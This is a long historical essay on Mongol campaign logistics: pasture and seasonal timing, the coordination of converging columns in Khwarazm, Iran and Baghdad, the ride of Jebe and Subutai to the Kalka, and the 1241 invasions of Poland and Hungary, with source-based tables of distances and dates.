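The Mongols often preferred to campaign in winter, which European armies usually avoided because there was little for their horses to eat. Mongol ponies put on fat in the summer pastures and were at their strongest in autumn. Di Cosmo, Wagner and Büntgen (2021), in *Climate and Environmental Context of the Mongol Invasion of Syria*, point out that Hülegü began his final advance on Baghdad at this time of year, in November 1257, as the heat in Iraq was easing. He also attacked Syria in winter, taking Aleppo in January 1260.

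Smith's marching timetable gives the ponies eight hours a day to graze. Bachmann and colleagues cite studies in which horses at pasture grazed for 9 to 16 hours a day, although they spent only about eight of those hours eating. Grazing can take even longer in autumn and winter, according to *Equine Milk Production and Valorization of Marginal Areas*. A pony on a long winter march was therefore probably eating less than it needed and using up its fat reserves. This would explain why Hülegü was willing to spend a whole summer in the mountains near Almalyk.

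Winter had advantages too. In Russia the rivers froze, and the army could ride across them. In the Middle East winter rain filled the rivers and made the grass grow. Smith also thinks that men and animals travelling close together kept one another warm.

A bad winter could stop an army, as one stopped Hülegü's at Shiburghan, because ponies can dig for grass only through thin, loose snow. Modern herders face the same danger. Li, Wang and colleagues report in *Assessment of grazing livestock balance on the Eastern Mongolian Plateau* (2024) that one severe winter killed 10 million animals, nearly a quarter of Mongolia's livestock.

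Keeping to the seasons also made the Mongols predictable. The Mamluks, the slave-soldiers who ruled Egypt, learned to attack the Crusaders and Cilician Armenia in spring and summer, when the Mongols were away in the highlands. They also sent men to burn the grass in northern Iraq. The Mamluks took a while to understand this pattern. In 1261 a caliph they had installed set out to retake Baghdad with only 400 men. Smith suspects that spies had found no Mongols in Iraq that summer and concluded they had gone for good. The caliph probably arrived just as a tümen was returning to its winter pastures, and 5,000 Mongols destroyed his force.

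### Families and flocks

A Mongol family normally lived off its sheep, goats and cattle, and Smith puts the minimum for a decent living at about 100 sheep. The 10,000 families of a tümen would therefore need about a million sheep. Herders count one horse as five sheep when comparing pasture needs, and *Monitoring and influencing factors of grassland livestock overload in Xinjiang* still uses that ratio. A million sheep would thus eat as much as 200,000 ponies. Adding the tümen's own 50,000 ponies brings the total to the equivalent of 250,000, five times what the soldiers needed without their families.

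The flocks' slow pace made this worse, although Smith elsewhere estimates that sheep could travel 4 miles (6 km) a day rather than 2 or 3 (3–5 km). If each pony ate 15 lb a day, a tümen with its flocks would need about 11 square miles (28 km²) of good pasture daily. Moving 2.5 miles (4 km) a day, it would have to graze a strip more than 4 miles (6 km) wide, compared with 240 yards for the soldiers alone.

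The Mongols could leave the flocks behind because of how they divided the work. Men looked after the horses and camels. Women drove the carts, milked the cows, made the butter and managed the household, so the family could support itself while the men were away. The families stayed in bases called *a'urughs*, which had their own pastures, officials and guards. Some of Hülegü's stayed in Mongolia, others stayed at Almalyk, and more stopped at Hamadan and Khanaqin as the army approached Baghdad.

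The evidence for ordinary soldiers is indirect. Smith admits that the sources contain nothing about their families, and in 1998 he had written that perhaps 600,000 women and children accompanied the Mongol forces in the Middle East. His later view fits the march better. He estimates that Hülegü's army averaged 9 miles (14 km) a day over the first stage, and an army with a full set of flocks could hardly have kept that pace.

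The separation became permanent for many men. Möngke sent one commander to guard the Indian frontier and told him he would be there forever, and the soldiers there took new wives. Even Hülegü left two of his four principal wives in Mongolia. The war over Möngke's succession kept him from sending for them until 1263, and they reached Iran in 1268, after he had died.

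## Separate columns that met on schedule: Khwarazm in 1219–1220 and Iran in 1256

The grass near one camp could feed at most about five full-strength tümens for a single night on good pasture, or one on desert steppe. Hülegü had about eight by the time he attacked Maymun Diz, so he had to spread them over several roads whatever his plan of attack. Smith adds in *«Тахиййат»* that separate routes helped the Mongols clear more of the country of supplies and enemies.

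Spreading out made an army easier to feed but harder to command. Military writers use the term converging columns for forces that advance by separate routes and meet at a chosen place and time. The method is risky because an enemy who keeps his army together can attack one column while the rest are days away, and a column that arrives early has to find grass for its horses while it waits.

### How the columns kept together

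Suppose two columns are 200 miles (320 km) apart and a rider covers 50 miles (80 km) a day. A general who sends a question waits eight days for the answer, and in that time his army could march 120 miles (190 km). The Mongols avoided most such questions by keeping to the timetable the kurultai had set and letting each general decide how to meet it. Jackson (2017), in *The Mongols and the Islamic World*, credits their mobility and communications with letting them keep to rigid timetables while their forces were far apart. They practiced similar coordination on a smaller scale in the annual winter hunt, when riders formed a vast ring and gradually closed it around the game.

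Discipline helped too, since a force that stops to loot will be late. In 1202 Chinggis had made it a capital offence to break off a pursuit for plunder before the victory was complete, and he later did the same for leaving one's unit. According to Juvaini's *History of the World-Conqueror*, the column of Jochi, Chinggis's eldest son, also included officers who represented the other princes, and Jochi had officers of his own in their armies. These officers presumably looked after their princes' interests, but they would also have given each column men who knew the other commanders.

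Scouts and riders could correct the plan on the way. The meeting place was usually the target itself, a city or castle that any local guide could find.

### The timetable of 1219–1220

Muhammad, the shah of Khwarazm, had plenty of warning of war. According to Timokhin's *The Conquest of Khwarezm by Mongol Troops (1219–1221)*, the governor of Otrar, the shah's main frontier city on the Syr Darya, had killed some 450 merchants travelling in a caravan from Mongol territory. The shah had approved the killing and put to death at least one of the envoys sent to demand redress. Chinggis then sent more envoys to announce that he was coming, and spent the summer of 1219 gathering his army on the river Irtysh. The shah garrisoned most of his troops in the towns of Transoxiana, the country between the Syr Darya and the Oxus, and withdrew south of the Oxus himself.

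The table below shows how soon he could have heard of each Mongol move. It assumes that he was at Balkh, in northern Afghanistan, and that a rider with fresh horses covered 50 miles a day. The distances are straight lines, so the real journeys took longer.

| Mongol move | Date | Distance, miles (km) | Days for a rider to reach Balkh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main army besieges Otrar | From autumn 1219 | – | 9, from Otrar |
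| Jochi goes down the Syr Darya to Jand | Probably reached Jand in April 1220 | 200 (320) from Otrar | 11, from Jand |
| 5,000 men go up the Syr Darya to Khujand | Winter 1219–20, exact date unknown | 190 (310) from Otrar | 6, from Khujand |
| Chinggis and his son Tolui go to Bukhara | Arrived February or early March 1220 | 290 (470) from Otrar | 5, from Bukhara |
| Chinggis and Tolui go on to Samarqand | City fell about 17 March 1220 | 135 (220) from Bukhara | 4, from Samarqand |

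**Otrar.** Chinggis left two other sons, Chaghadai and Ögedei, to carry on the siege. Juvaini says the town held out for five months, until a commander whom the shah had sent with reinforcements slipped out through a gate at night and the Mongols came in through the same gate. The citadel lasted another month. The shah could have learned of the siege within about nine days, which left him months to send help, but none came.

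**The lower Syr Darya.** Jochi stormed the town of Sighnaq after seven days and took several smaller places. The commander at Jand fled across the desert with his army before Jochi arrived. Juvaini dates that arrival to April 1219, which can't be right, because Chinggis's army was still on the Irtysh that summer. If Juvaini's date is exactly a year too early, Jochi reached Jand about three weeks after Samarqand had fallen, over 500 miles (800 km) from the shah, and any news of him would have come too late to matter. Jochi then withdrew to the steppe instead of joining his father at Samarqand. Jackson suggests that his job was to stop the Qangli, the Turkic nomads who provided most of the shah's soldiers, from sending reinforcements or sheltering fugitives.

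**Khujand.** The detachment of 5,000 took the town of Fanakat on the fourth day but was held up at Khujand, where the commander Temür Malik held an island fort beyond the range of bows and catapults. The shah could have heard about the attack in about a week, and the fort held out long enough for a relief force to have made a difference. Instead the Mongols brought reinforcements, some of them from Bukhara and Samarqand, which suggests that the siege continued after those cities fell.

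Temür Malik escaped downriver from Khujand with seventy boats and broke through a chain at Fanakat. But word of him had reached Jochi, who put troops and siege engines on both banks at Jand and blocked the river with a bridge of boats. Jand is about 380 miles (610 km) from Khujand, so Mongol riders must have overtaken the boats. Juvaini tells this as a hero's adventure, and his figure of 70,000 besiegers against a thousand men is hard to believe. Still, the episode is the clearest case in the campaign of one column acting on news from another.

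**Bukhara.** Chinggis learned at Otrar how strong Samarqand's defences were and decided to take Bukhara first, so the plan evidently left room for changes. A local Turkmen guided him by a little-used road. Juvaini, who travelled it in 1251–52, says people had called it the Khan's Road ever since. The army appeared without warning at dawn before the small town of Zarnuq. At the next town, Nur, the advance party held ladders in front of their horses, and the watchman took them for merchants. The townspeople could not believe Chinggis had come in person.

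Juvaini describes surprise at those two towns but not at Bukhara. Nur is about 85 miles (140 km) from Bukhara, or six days' march, so the people of Bukhara may have had several days' notice. That was too little for the shah to send help. A rider needed about five days to bring him the news, and a relief army marching 15 miles (24 km) a day would have needed another 17 to cover the 250 miles (400 km) from Balkh. By then Chinggis would have been at Bukhara for a fortnight. Part of the garrison rode out, and the Mongols destroyed it near the Oxus. The city opened its gates the next day, although the citadel fought on. Chinggis told the leading citizens that the countryside had no fodder and ordered them to "fill our horses' bellies" from the city's grain stores, so capturing Bukhara solved the supply problem that the winter march had created.

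**Samarqand.** The shah could have heard about Bukhara before Chinggis reached Samarqand. The march took at least nine days at 15 miles a day, and probably longer because Chinggis brought a crowd of conscripts from Bukhara. People had expected Samarqand to hold out for years, but it surrendered within days, and the citadel soon followed. According to the historian Ibn al-Athir, whom Jackson cites, the Mongols had grouped the prisoners in tens and given each group a banner, and the defenders mistook them for soldiers.

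The campaign is famous for the meeting at Samarqand, where Chaghadai and Ögedei joined their father from Otrar, 230 miles (370 km) away, but the recorded dates conflict. If the siege of Otrar began in October and lasted six months, it ended in April, but Samarqand fell in March according to Juzjani, who lived through the invasion. Juvaini's date for Samarqand, with the year corrected, is May or June. That would have given the princes time to arrive, but his translator J. A. Boyle prefers March, because Juvaini later says that Chinggis spent the spring near the captured city. If March is right, either Otrar fell sooner than Juvaini thought, or the princes arrived after the fighting.

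### Jebe's route and the size of the armies

Some accounts add a further column, which is not among the four prongs Jackson counts. Weapons and Warfare's *Khwarezmid Empire (1190–1220), on the eve of the Mongol conquests* has Jebe and Jochi lead 30,000 men over high mountain passes in winter to the Ferghana valley, east of Khujand, with couriers carrying them orders from the main army. This would be a good example of coordination, and a threat from that side might have drawn the shah's attention away from Otrar. In Jackson's and Juvaini's accounts, however, Jochi leaves from Otrar, and Jebe's part in the invasion begins at Samarqand, when Chinggis sends him after the shah. Jebe had hunted down another enemy in the Pamir mountains shortly before the war, and later writers may have combined the two expeditions.

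The silence of other sources is not conclusive, because a real column could evidently leave very little trace. Boyle notes that Muslim historians of the time also say nothing about Jochi's march down the Syr Darya. Only Juvaini, who wrote forty years later, and brief Chinese notices mention it.

Historians disagree even more about the size of the armies. Juvaini gives the shah 60,000 men at Otrar, 110,000 at Samarqand and 20,000 or more at Bukhara, at least 190,000 in all. Sverdrup puts the shah's whole army at about 40,000, not counting some town militias, and the Mongols at 75,000 or more. The 40,000 figure depends on his guess that chroniclers exaggerated both armies in the same proportion. Jackson thinks the Mongols were usually outnumbered. He cites a figure of 95,000 for all of Chinggis's steppe troops, many of whom were still fighting in China, and recent estimates that tümens averaged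 only 60% of their nominal strength.

### The shah's divided army

At the time, the shah's son Jalal al-Din criticized the strategy of putting the army into garrisons, and historians have done so ever since. Davis (2022), in *The Shah and the Great Khan*, argues that Khwarazm had more men than the Mongols and fell because it divided its army among its cities and because its politics were dysfunctional. Subordinate lords were unreliable, and the shah's mother, Terken Khatun, was a rival power.

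The shah had reasons for dividing his army among garrisons. He may have thought that nomads could not take walled cities and would eventually go home. He also distrusted his Qangli troops, whom he suspected of preferring his mother, Terken Khatun, and around the time he left Balkh he learned that they were plotting to kill him. A single large army might have been more dangerous to him than a dozen garrisons. He had held Transoxiana for less than ten years and most of Afghanistan for less than six. A quarrel with the caliph also made it hard for him to call for a holy war. Chinggis knew about some of this. He offered Terken Khatun peace and sent the shah forged letters that made some Khwarazmian commanders look like traitors.

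Whether the strategy was a mistake depends partly on the numbers. The shah wasted his main advantage if Davis is right about manpower, but would probably have lost a pitched battle if Sverdrup is right. Jackson leaves that question open, but thinks even a defeat in the field would have been better for the towns, because they would have had to surrender at once. Large garrisons instead encouraged them to resist and provoked the Mongols to worse massacres.

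The timetable mostly supports the critics. At Otrar the shah had months to respond, so slow news can't explain why he sent no relief. At Bukhara he had too little time, but even with another month's warning he would have had no field army to send. His strategy also removed the main risk in Chinggis's plan. The Mongol forces at Jand and Khujand were some 25 days' march apart, and a concentrated enemy could have attacked either one alone. Jalal al-Din showed in 1221 that such attacks could work. He gathered about 60,000 men at Ghazna, in Afghanistan, and beat two separate Mongol forces before Chinggis brought up his main army and defeated him on the Indus that November.

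### Maymun Diz, 1256

The advance on Maymun Diz is better dated than anything in 1220. Hülegü set out from Bistam, in north-eastern Iran, on 2 September 1256 and divided his army into three. He led the centre through Rayy, near modern Tehran. The left wing went through Semnan, and the right followed the Caspian shore, where it could cut the castle off from help and stop its lord, Khurshah, from escaping. Three more tümens came from the Golden Horde, the lands of Jochi's descendants. One travelled east of the Caspian and two came down its western side through the Caucasus.

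The centre covered about 400 miles (640 km) in 67 days and arrived on 7 November. Smith says that the other corps arrived almost simultaneously and that the wings' routes were about as long as the centre's. He gives a precise date only for Hülegü's own column, so we can't tell whether "almost" means two days or ten.

The slow pace probably made it easier to arrive on time. At the 9.3 miles (15 km) a day that the same army had managed earlier that summer, the march would have taken 43 days. Hülegü therefore had more than three weeks to spare for bad roads, grazing and waiting for the others. An army marching at its maximum speed would have had no such margin.

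Smith thinks that the Mongols arranged the meeting with the Golden Horde at the kurultai of 1253. Two of the Horde's commanders had been in Mongolia with Hülegü and left at about the time he did, presumably with instructions. The kurultai could decide the target and who was to come, but nobody could have known three years ahead that Hülegü would lose a winter to snow at Shiburghan, so messengers must have supplied the date later. Jackson suggests that such arrangements also slowed Hülegü, partly explaining his pace, because he had to stop at agreed places to collect other princes' troops.

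Khurshah knew the columns were coming. He had stalled for weeks, sending out a brother, his vizier and then an infant son while failing to demolish his castles as Hülegü demanded. But the columns left him no way to escape. Unusually mild weather kept the mountain roads open, and the Mongols formed a ring nearly six leagues long around the castle. He surrendered about a week after the fighting began.

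Hülegü was lucky to catch Khurshah where he did. Smith considers Alamut and some other Ismaili castles much stronger, and Alamut surrendered only after Khurshah, by then a prisoner, helped persuade its garrison. Lambasar held out for a year. Girdkuh, which the Mongols had first besieged before Hülegü reached Iran, lasted until December 1271.

### Baghdad, 1258

Hülegü used the same method against Baghdad with about fifteen tümens. By Smith's count, he led four from Hamadan, three came from Khuzistan in south-western Iran, and six approached the Tigris above the city. Two more, under the general Baiju, marched from Anatolia and crossed to the west bank, where two of the six joined them. The armies finished surrounding the city on 22 January 1258.

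Before the Mongols surrounded Baghdad, the caliph's army attacked their force west of the Tigris. This was a sound plan, because the river separated that force from Hülegü. The battle was undecided until the Mongols opened the dams of a lake and flooded their opponents, and the survivors retreated into the city. The caliph's army had already been weakened in 1252–53, when, according to Jackson, many soldiers left for Syria because the government had stopped paying them.

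## The ride around the Caspian and the battle of the Kalka, 1220–1223

In spring 1220 Chinggis sent Jebe and Subutai from Samarqand to catch the shah. Over the next three years they crossed Iran, the Caucasus and the steppe north of the Black Sea, then returned around the northern end of the Caspian. Unlike the generals whose columns closed in on Samarqand and Baghdad, they were too far from other Mongol forces to hope for help if they got into trouble.

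### From Samarqand to the Black Sea steppe

The shah fled west across Iran and died of pneumonia on an island in the Caspian around the end of 1220. His death completed the generals' mission. Çelik writes in *The Battle of Kalka and Its Consequences* that they asked Chinggis for permission to continue and set off without waiting for his reply.

The speed of this force astonished people at the time. Ibn al-Athir, in *On The Tatars, 1220-1221CE*, wrote that it went from Transoxiana to Azerbaijan in less than a year, whereas even Alexander took about ten years to make his conquests. He noticed that the Mongols had no supply train, but he blamed the shah for the lack of resistance. The shah had killed the neighbouring kings and ruled alone, so nobody was left to stop the Mongols once they had beaten him.

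The Mongols spent the winter on the Mughan steppe, a lowland in Azerbaijan, and fought a Georgian army of 10,000 early in 1221. Sinor thinks the Mongols, with so small a force, did not intend to occupy Georgia permanently. They went back to Iran in the spring, sacked Hamadan, and returned to Georgia in the autumn.

In the second Georgian battle, the Mongols used a feigned retreat. Subutai attacked with part of the army and soon fell back. The Georgians, still fresh, rode after him, and Jebe's men, who had stayed behind in ambush, helped surround them. Rashid al-Din gives 30,000 Georgian dead, which is probably an exaggeration. The trick works because pursuers can't easily tell a feigned retreat from a real one. A commander who calls off the chase may let a beaten enemy escape, but if he continues, the faster horses pull ahead and he loses control of his men. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica,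 Jebe had already used a false retreat to take the Jin dynasty's eastern capital, modern Liaoyang.

The Mongols forced ten men from Shirvan to guide them through the Caucasus, and killed one to frighten the rest. They lost their siege engines on the crossing, and by one account hundreds of men died of cold. On the far side they met an alliance between the Alans of the northern Caucasus and the Kipchaks, Turkic nomads of the steppe whom Europeans called Cumans and the Rus called Polovtsy.

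The Mongols could not beat the Alans and Kipchaks together, so they sent the Kipchaks gifts and a message claiming that Mongols and Kipchaks were of the same race, that the Alans were strangers to both, and that there would be plenty of plunder to share. The Kipchaks went home. The Mongols crushed the Alans, then attacked the scattered Kipchaks, killed two of their leaders and took back the gifts. They wintered on the Kipchak pastures in 1222–23 and plundered the Crimean port of Sudak. Some accounts date the raid to January, while Çelik dates it to spring.

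### How the Rus princes came to the Kalka

One group of Kipchaks fled to the Dnieper under a leader named Kotian, whose son-in-law was Mstislav the Bold, prince of Galicia. Kotian brought horses, camels and girls as presents and warned that the Mongols would take the princes' lands next. In *The Chronicle of Novgorod*, Mstislav makes a more practical argument to the other princes, that without their help the Kipchaks would surrender to the Mongols and make them stronger.

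The princes met in Kiev and decided to fight outside their own lands. Their troops began gathering on the Dnieper in April 1223. Yuri of Vladimir, an old rival of some of the others, stayed home and sent a nephew, who arrived too late.

The princes therefore had enough warning of the war to hold a council, assemble an army and attack first, although the Mongol attack at the Kalka took them by surprise.

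The Mongols sent envoys to say that their quarrel was only with the Kipchaks, and invited the princes to drive the fugitives away and keep their goods. The princes had good reason to refuse. Kotian's people could have told them that the Mongols had used much the same approach to separate the Kipchaks from the Alans, and had then attacked the Kipchaks too. But the princes also killed the envoys, which gained them nothing and made it much more dangerous to surrender later. A second embassy challenged the princes to fight, and they let those envoys go.

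Mstislav the Bold then crossed the Dnieper with 1,000 men and beat the Mongol outposts. Later writers have recast this skirmish as a Mongol trick. In National Geographic's version, Subutai sent out 2,000 poorly equipped horsemen with orders to panic. The Novgorod chronicler mentions no decoys. He writes that the beaten Mongols hid their commander, Gemya-Beg, alive in the earth of a burial mound, and that the Kipchaks found and killed him with Mstislav's permission.

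The whole army crossed the river and followed the Mongols east for nine days, or eight by Çelik's count. Astaykin (2024), in *The nine geographic notes about the campaign and battle*, used place-names in the early chronicles to reconstruct the allies' route, but the site of the battle is still uncertain. If the allies crossed near the island of Khortitsa and the Kalka is the modern Kalchik, the distance was about 120 miles (190 km) in a straight line. The Mongols would have been retreating at roughly 13 to 15 miles (21–24 km) a day, an ordinary pace for one of their armies. Even at that pace, any infantry marching 10 miles (16 km) a day would have ended up 30 to 40 miles (48–64 km) behind the horsemen.

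Çelik thinks the Mongols retreated to tire the Rus soldiers and lead them to ground that Jebe and Subutai had chosen. The Novgorod chronicler mentions no such plan and writes that the princes travelled "all together". The generals may have planned the retreat from the start, or they may have been withdrawing from a larger army until they saw a chance to turn on it.

On 31 May the allies reached the Kalka without sending patrols to scout the area. Mstislav the Bold, Daniil of Volhynia and the Kipchaks crossed, while Mstislav of Kiev stayed on a stony hill above the river. Çelik believes Mstislav the Bold wanted the victory for himself. The Mongols attacked, the Kipchaks fled, and their horses trampled the Rus princes' camp before the men there could form up. Mstislav of Kiev watched from his hill and did not move.

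He held out there behind a stockade for three days, until a man fighting alongside the Mongols swore on the cross that they would let the princes go for ransom. The Mongols killed his soldiers, laid boards over the captured princes and suffocated them by sitting on top to eat dinner. Other Mongols chased the survivors to the Dnieper, where Mstislav the Bold crossed and then cut the boats loose. According to the chronicle, only one in ten of the ordinary troops came home.

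Divided command explains much of this. The princes of Galicia, Kiev and Chernigov, all named Mstislav, were on bad terms, and none could give the others orders. A single commander could have stopped after four or five days, let the rear catch up and sent out patrols, but a prince who stopped would have left the plunder and the credit to his rivals. At the river they couldn't agree on whether to cross.

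### The size of the armies and the date

The popular figure for the Rus and Kipchak army is 80,000. Çelik accepts it but notes that another historian gives 30,000. Recent estimates are far lower, at about 15,000, or 8,000 according to Sverdrup. Estimates for the Mongols run from 20,000 to 60,000, and Juvaini gives 30,000. Two tümens nominally had 20,000 men and would have had fewer after three years of fighting. If the low figures for the Rus and Kipchaks are right, the Mongols may have had the larger army, so we should be careful about treating the Kalka as a victory of skill over numbers.

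The year of the battle is uncertain because Rus chroniclers counted from the creation of the world and did not all start the year at the same time. *The Chronicle of Novgorod* places the battle in 6732, which can mean 1223 or 1224. Another chronicle supports the usual date of 1223. It says that the first attack fell on a Tuesday, and that day, eight days before 31 May, was a Tuesday in 1223, a Thursday in 1224 and a Monday in 1222. A few historians still prefer 1222, partly because a date of 1223 leaves the Mongols on the steppe for over a year with little to do.

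### How fast the expedition travelled

The route from Samarqand to the Kalka is about 4,500 miles (7,300 km) long, measured in straight lines between the main recorded places. The table uses 1 April 1220 as the assumed date that Jebe and Subutai set out. It splits the journey at the ends of 1220 and 1221 because few stages have exact dates.

| Stage | Period | Miles (km), straight lines | Miles (km) a day, with halts |
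|---|---|---|---|
| Samarqand to the Mughan steppe | April–December 1220 | 1,630 (2,620) | 5.9 (9.6) |
| Mughan to Georgia, back to Hamadan, and to Georgia again | 1221 | 1,260 (2,030) | 3.5 (5.6) |
| Georgia to the Caucasus, Crimea, the Dnieper and the Kalka | January 1222 – May 1223 | 1,625 (2,615) | 3.1 (5.1) |
| Whole route | 1,155 days | 4,515 (7,265) | 3.9 (6.3) |

The actual roads were longer. If they added a quarter to the distance, the force averaged about 5 miles (8 km) a day, only a mile a day more than Hülegü's army averaged on its way to Baghdad. If the battle took place in 1222, the average was about 7 miles (11 km) a day.

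At a normal march rate of 15 miles (24 km) a day, the whole route would have taken about 375 days, which leaves 780 days for everything else. Two winter camps of three months each would account for about 180 of those, although the Mongols also fought in Georgia during the first winter. They spent the other 600 or so on sieges, raids, negotiations and grazing, but nobody recorded how long each took.

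The pursuit was faster than the rest, averaging more than 7 miles (12 km) a day with the same allowance for roads, including the time the Mongols spent taking cities. Small parties close behind the shah presumably rode much harder, but there is no surviving record of their daily distances. The main force did not need to be exceptionally fast, since at 15 miles (24 km) a day it would have covered the stage in about 136 days, half the time available.

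The return may have been the fastest part of the expedition. In autumn 1223 the Mongols attacked the Volga Bulgars, a trading people on the middle Volga. The Bulgars fell back, drew the Mongols into an ambush and beat them, much as the Mongols had beaten the Georgians. The survivors then crossed the steppe to rejoin Chinggis. If they reached him near the Syr Darya by the end of the year, they averaged about 12 miles (19 km) a day from the Kalka, including the pursuit to the Dnieper.

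### Decisions without orders from Chinggis

Jebe and Subutai had no practical alternative to what military writers call delegated command, in which a ruler sets the aim and the general on the spot decides how to achieve it. The Mughan steppe is about 1,050 miles (1,700 km) from Balkh, so even a rider covering 50 miles (80 km) a day would have needed six weeks to carry a question to Chinggis near the Oxus and bring back the answer.

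The Dnieper is about 1,600 miles (2,600 km) from the Syr Darya, and a reply would have taken nine weeks. The princes began to gather in April and crossed the river in late May. If the generals had asked for instructions when the first Rus troops appeared, the answer would have arrived after the battle. Even nine weeks would have required fresh horses all the way. *Conquest and Withdrawal* (Pow, 2020) questions whether the Mongols had an unbroken postal relay across that steppe even in 1241–42, and in 1223 much of the country was still hostile.

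Because the generals did not have to wait for orders, they could make the Kipchaks an offer, go back on it, and fight or retreat as they chose, while their opponents had to consult allies at each step. But nobody could stop the generals from making a mistake, as they did against the Bulgars, and they could not count on reinforcements. Some historians think they were waiting for Jochi to bring more men, and that he never came because he was ill or had quarrelled with his family.

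### A planned reconnaissance?

Çelik's view that a manhunt turned into an exploration fits the evidence better than the common view among historians that the expedition was a reconnaissance for a later invasion. Generals with orders to explore Europe would not have needed to ask permission once the shah was dead. The Mongols certainly learned a great deal, and Subutai used it when he returned to conquer the Rus lands after 1236. Others think that Chinggis already meant to conquer the Kipchaks and had given Jochi the main part in the war. That would explain why the generals expected Jochi, but they could have hoped for his help without any such plan.

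Pow, in *The Last Campaign and Death of Jebe Noyan*, notes that scholars and popular writers tend to give the expedition aims that the sources do not mention. He also argues that Gemya-Beg, the commander whom the Kipchaks dug out of the burial mound, was Jebe. *Beg* is a title, and Gemya sounds much like the Russian pronunciation of Yeme, a Turkic form of Jebe's name that early Persian authors used. Jebe also disappears from the record at about this time, and Pow suggests that Mongol writers kept quiet about his death because it was disgraceful.

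The identification is plausible but far from certain. The *Yuan Shi* records only briefly that the army returned and Jebe died, which suggests that he died at the end of the campaign. Another historian thought he died in the Bulgar ambush. The Novgorod chronicler was also unreliable on Mongol names. He calls the two generals who besieged the stockade Tsigirkan and Teshukan, and Pow himself thinks these are the names of Chinggis Khan and Jochi, who were far away. The chronicler could also have attached Jebe's name to the wrong man.

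If Pow is right, the Mongols lost one of their two commanders in the skirmish on the Dnieper, a serious defeat that they are unlikely to have staged as bait. Subutai would then have managed the retreat and won the battle alone, within about nine days of losing the man who had shared command with him since Samarqand. Pow thinks the loss also affected how the Mongols judged their enemies west of the Volga and how thoroughly they prepared before coming back.

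## Poland and Hungary in 1241

In March 1241 the Mongols broke through a pass in the Carpathians, and three days later some of them were close to Pest, on the Danube. This ride has become a standard example of Mongol speed, though only a detachment can have made it. On 9 April a Mongol army beat the duke of Silesia at Legnica in Poland, and on 11 April another beat the king of Hungary at Mohi. The closeness of the two dates is probably a coincidence, although the battles have become a standard example of Mongol timing.

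Most of the detail comes from two churchmen. Master Roger wrote his letter, printed with Anonymus's *The Deeds of the Hungarians*, soon after escaping Mongol captivity, but he relied on others for what happened at Pest and Mohi. Thomas of Split lived on the Adriatic coast, where the king later took refuge, and probably spoke to members of his party. For the Mongol side, historians depend heavily on a biography of Subutai in the *Yuan Shi*. Atwood explains in Nagy's *The Mongols in Central Europe* (2024) that colleagues and relatives produced such biographies to record a dead officer's achievements and protect his descendants' privileges.

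### The columns and their routes

Kiev fell on 6 December 1240. Batu's army then took 96 days to reach the Verecke pass, about 350 miles (560 km) away in a straight line. It averaged under 4 miles (6 km) a day, including halts and the capture of towns on the way. According to Roger, the Mongols first drew back four or five days' journey from the Hungarian border and left the land there untouched, so that they would find food and fodder when they returned and no news of them would reach Hungary.

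The table gives straight-line distances between the main places on each route. Mongol accounts mention five routes, so one of these army columns may have divided.

| Commanders | Route | Miles (km) | Apparent task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orda and Baidar | Sandomierz, Kraków, Wrocław, Legnica, then Moravia | 280 (450) to Legnica | Stop the Poles from helping Hungary |
| Batu, Shiban and Subutai | Verecke pass to the Hungarian plain | 210 (340) from the pass to Pest | Defeat the royal army |
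| Qadan and Büri | Rodna, Bistrița, Cluj, Oradea | 155 (250) | Take northern Transylvania |
| Böchek | Brașov, Sibiu, then west | 70 (115) from Brașov to Sibiu | Take southern Transylvania |

The Transylvanian dates below come from a set of annals that Pow considers neglected.

| Date | Region | Event |
|---|---|---|
| About 25 December 1240 | Hungary | King Béla IV hears that the Mongols are raiding near his border |
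| 13 February 1241 | Poland | Sandomierz falls |
| 12 March | Carpathians | Batu's men force the Verecke pass |
| 15 March | Hungarian plain | Mongol riders are half a day from Pest |
| 17 March | Hungarian plain | Mongols destroy Vác, north of Pest |
| 18 March | Poland | Orda and Baidar's column wins at Chmielnik |
| 22–24 March | Poland | The Mongols reach and take Kraków |
| 31 March | Transylvania | Rodna falls |
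| 2 April | Transylvania, Poland | Bistrița falls; Mongols attack Wrocław |
| 4 April | Transylvania | Brașov falls |
| 9 April | Poland | Battle of Legnica |
| 11 April | Hungary, Transylvania | Battle of Mohi; Sibiu falls |

The Mongol column in Poland averaged about 5 miles (8 km) a day from Sandomierz to Legnica. It moved fastest between Kraków and Wrocław, covering 13 to 16 miles (21–26 km) a day, a normal march rate for a Mongol army.

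### The ride to Pest

Denis, the count palatine (the king's chief officer), commanded the force at the Verecke pass. The Mongols killed almost all his men on 12 March. Roger writes that by Friday 15 March they were half a day's journey from Pest, and his modern editors calculate that an advance detachment had covered 300 km (186 miles) in three days.

The map supports them. Roger also describes Vác as half a day from Pest, and the editors put it about 25 miles (40 km) away. The pass is 210 miles from Pest, so subtracting 25 leaves 185 miles (298 km), or 62 miles (99 km) a day over three days. Roads bend, so the real distance was longer. If the bends added a fifth, the riders averaged about 74 miles (119 km) a day. But Roger gives no times of day. If the riders left early on the 12th, straight after the fight, and arrived late on the 15th, they had nearly four days, and the straight-line average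 falls to about 46 miles (75 km) a day.

A full army could not have covered 62 miles a day, because its horses would have had too little time to graze, and by the middle of March the old grass was nearly gone. A few hundred or a few thousand men with five good ponies each could have managed it. They could have ridden each pony only 12 to 15 miles (19–24 km) a day, and the ponies could have lived on their own fat and whatever the men found in barns for a few days, but no longer. At an army's usual 15 miles (24 km) a day, the same journey takes over 12 days, so a full army would have arrived around 24 March.

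Pow argues that Batu stayed in north-eastern Hungary and sent his brother Shiban ahead with 10,000 men, perhaps with Subutai, to lure the king out. Many other accounts have Batu take his whole army to Pest and then retreat, drawing the Hungarians after him. Pow's version fits the distances better, because in the other the main army marches for a fortnight to reach Pest and turns back almost at once. Shiban's 10,000 may not all have arrived on 15 March. Roger describes parties that came to burn villages, left, and came back, which a small advance force could have done while the rest caught up.

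Denis escaped from the pass and rode day and night to King Béla. He seems to have arrived at about the same time as the raiders, so the enemy was already within half a day of Pest when Béla learned that the pass had fallen.

### Béla's warnings and the muster

Béla had known about the Mongols for years. In his *Letter on the Life of the Tartars*, probably written in early 1238, Friar Julian reported what he had learned near the Rus frontier. Church leaders and princes copied the letter widely. Julian also reported a Mongol demand that Béla submit and stop protecting the Cumans, or Kipchaks. The Mongols pointed out that the Cumans lived in tents and might escape, but that Béla had towns and castles and could not.

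After the news at Christmas 1240, Béla sent Denis to the pass and told the nobles and castle troops to be ready when he called. Few took this seriously. People had heard such rumours before, and some thought the bishops had invented this one to avoid going to a church council in Rome. Roger points out that Archbishop Ugrin of Kalocsa had in fact already ordered galleys in Venice for the journey, and that the king had made him cancel the trip.

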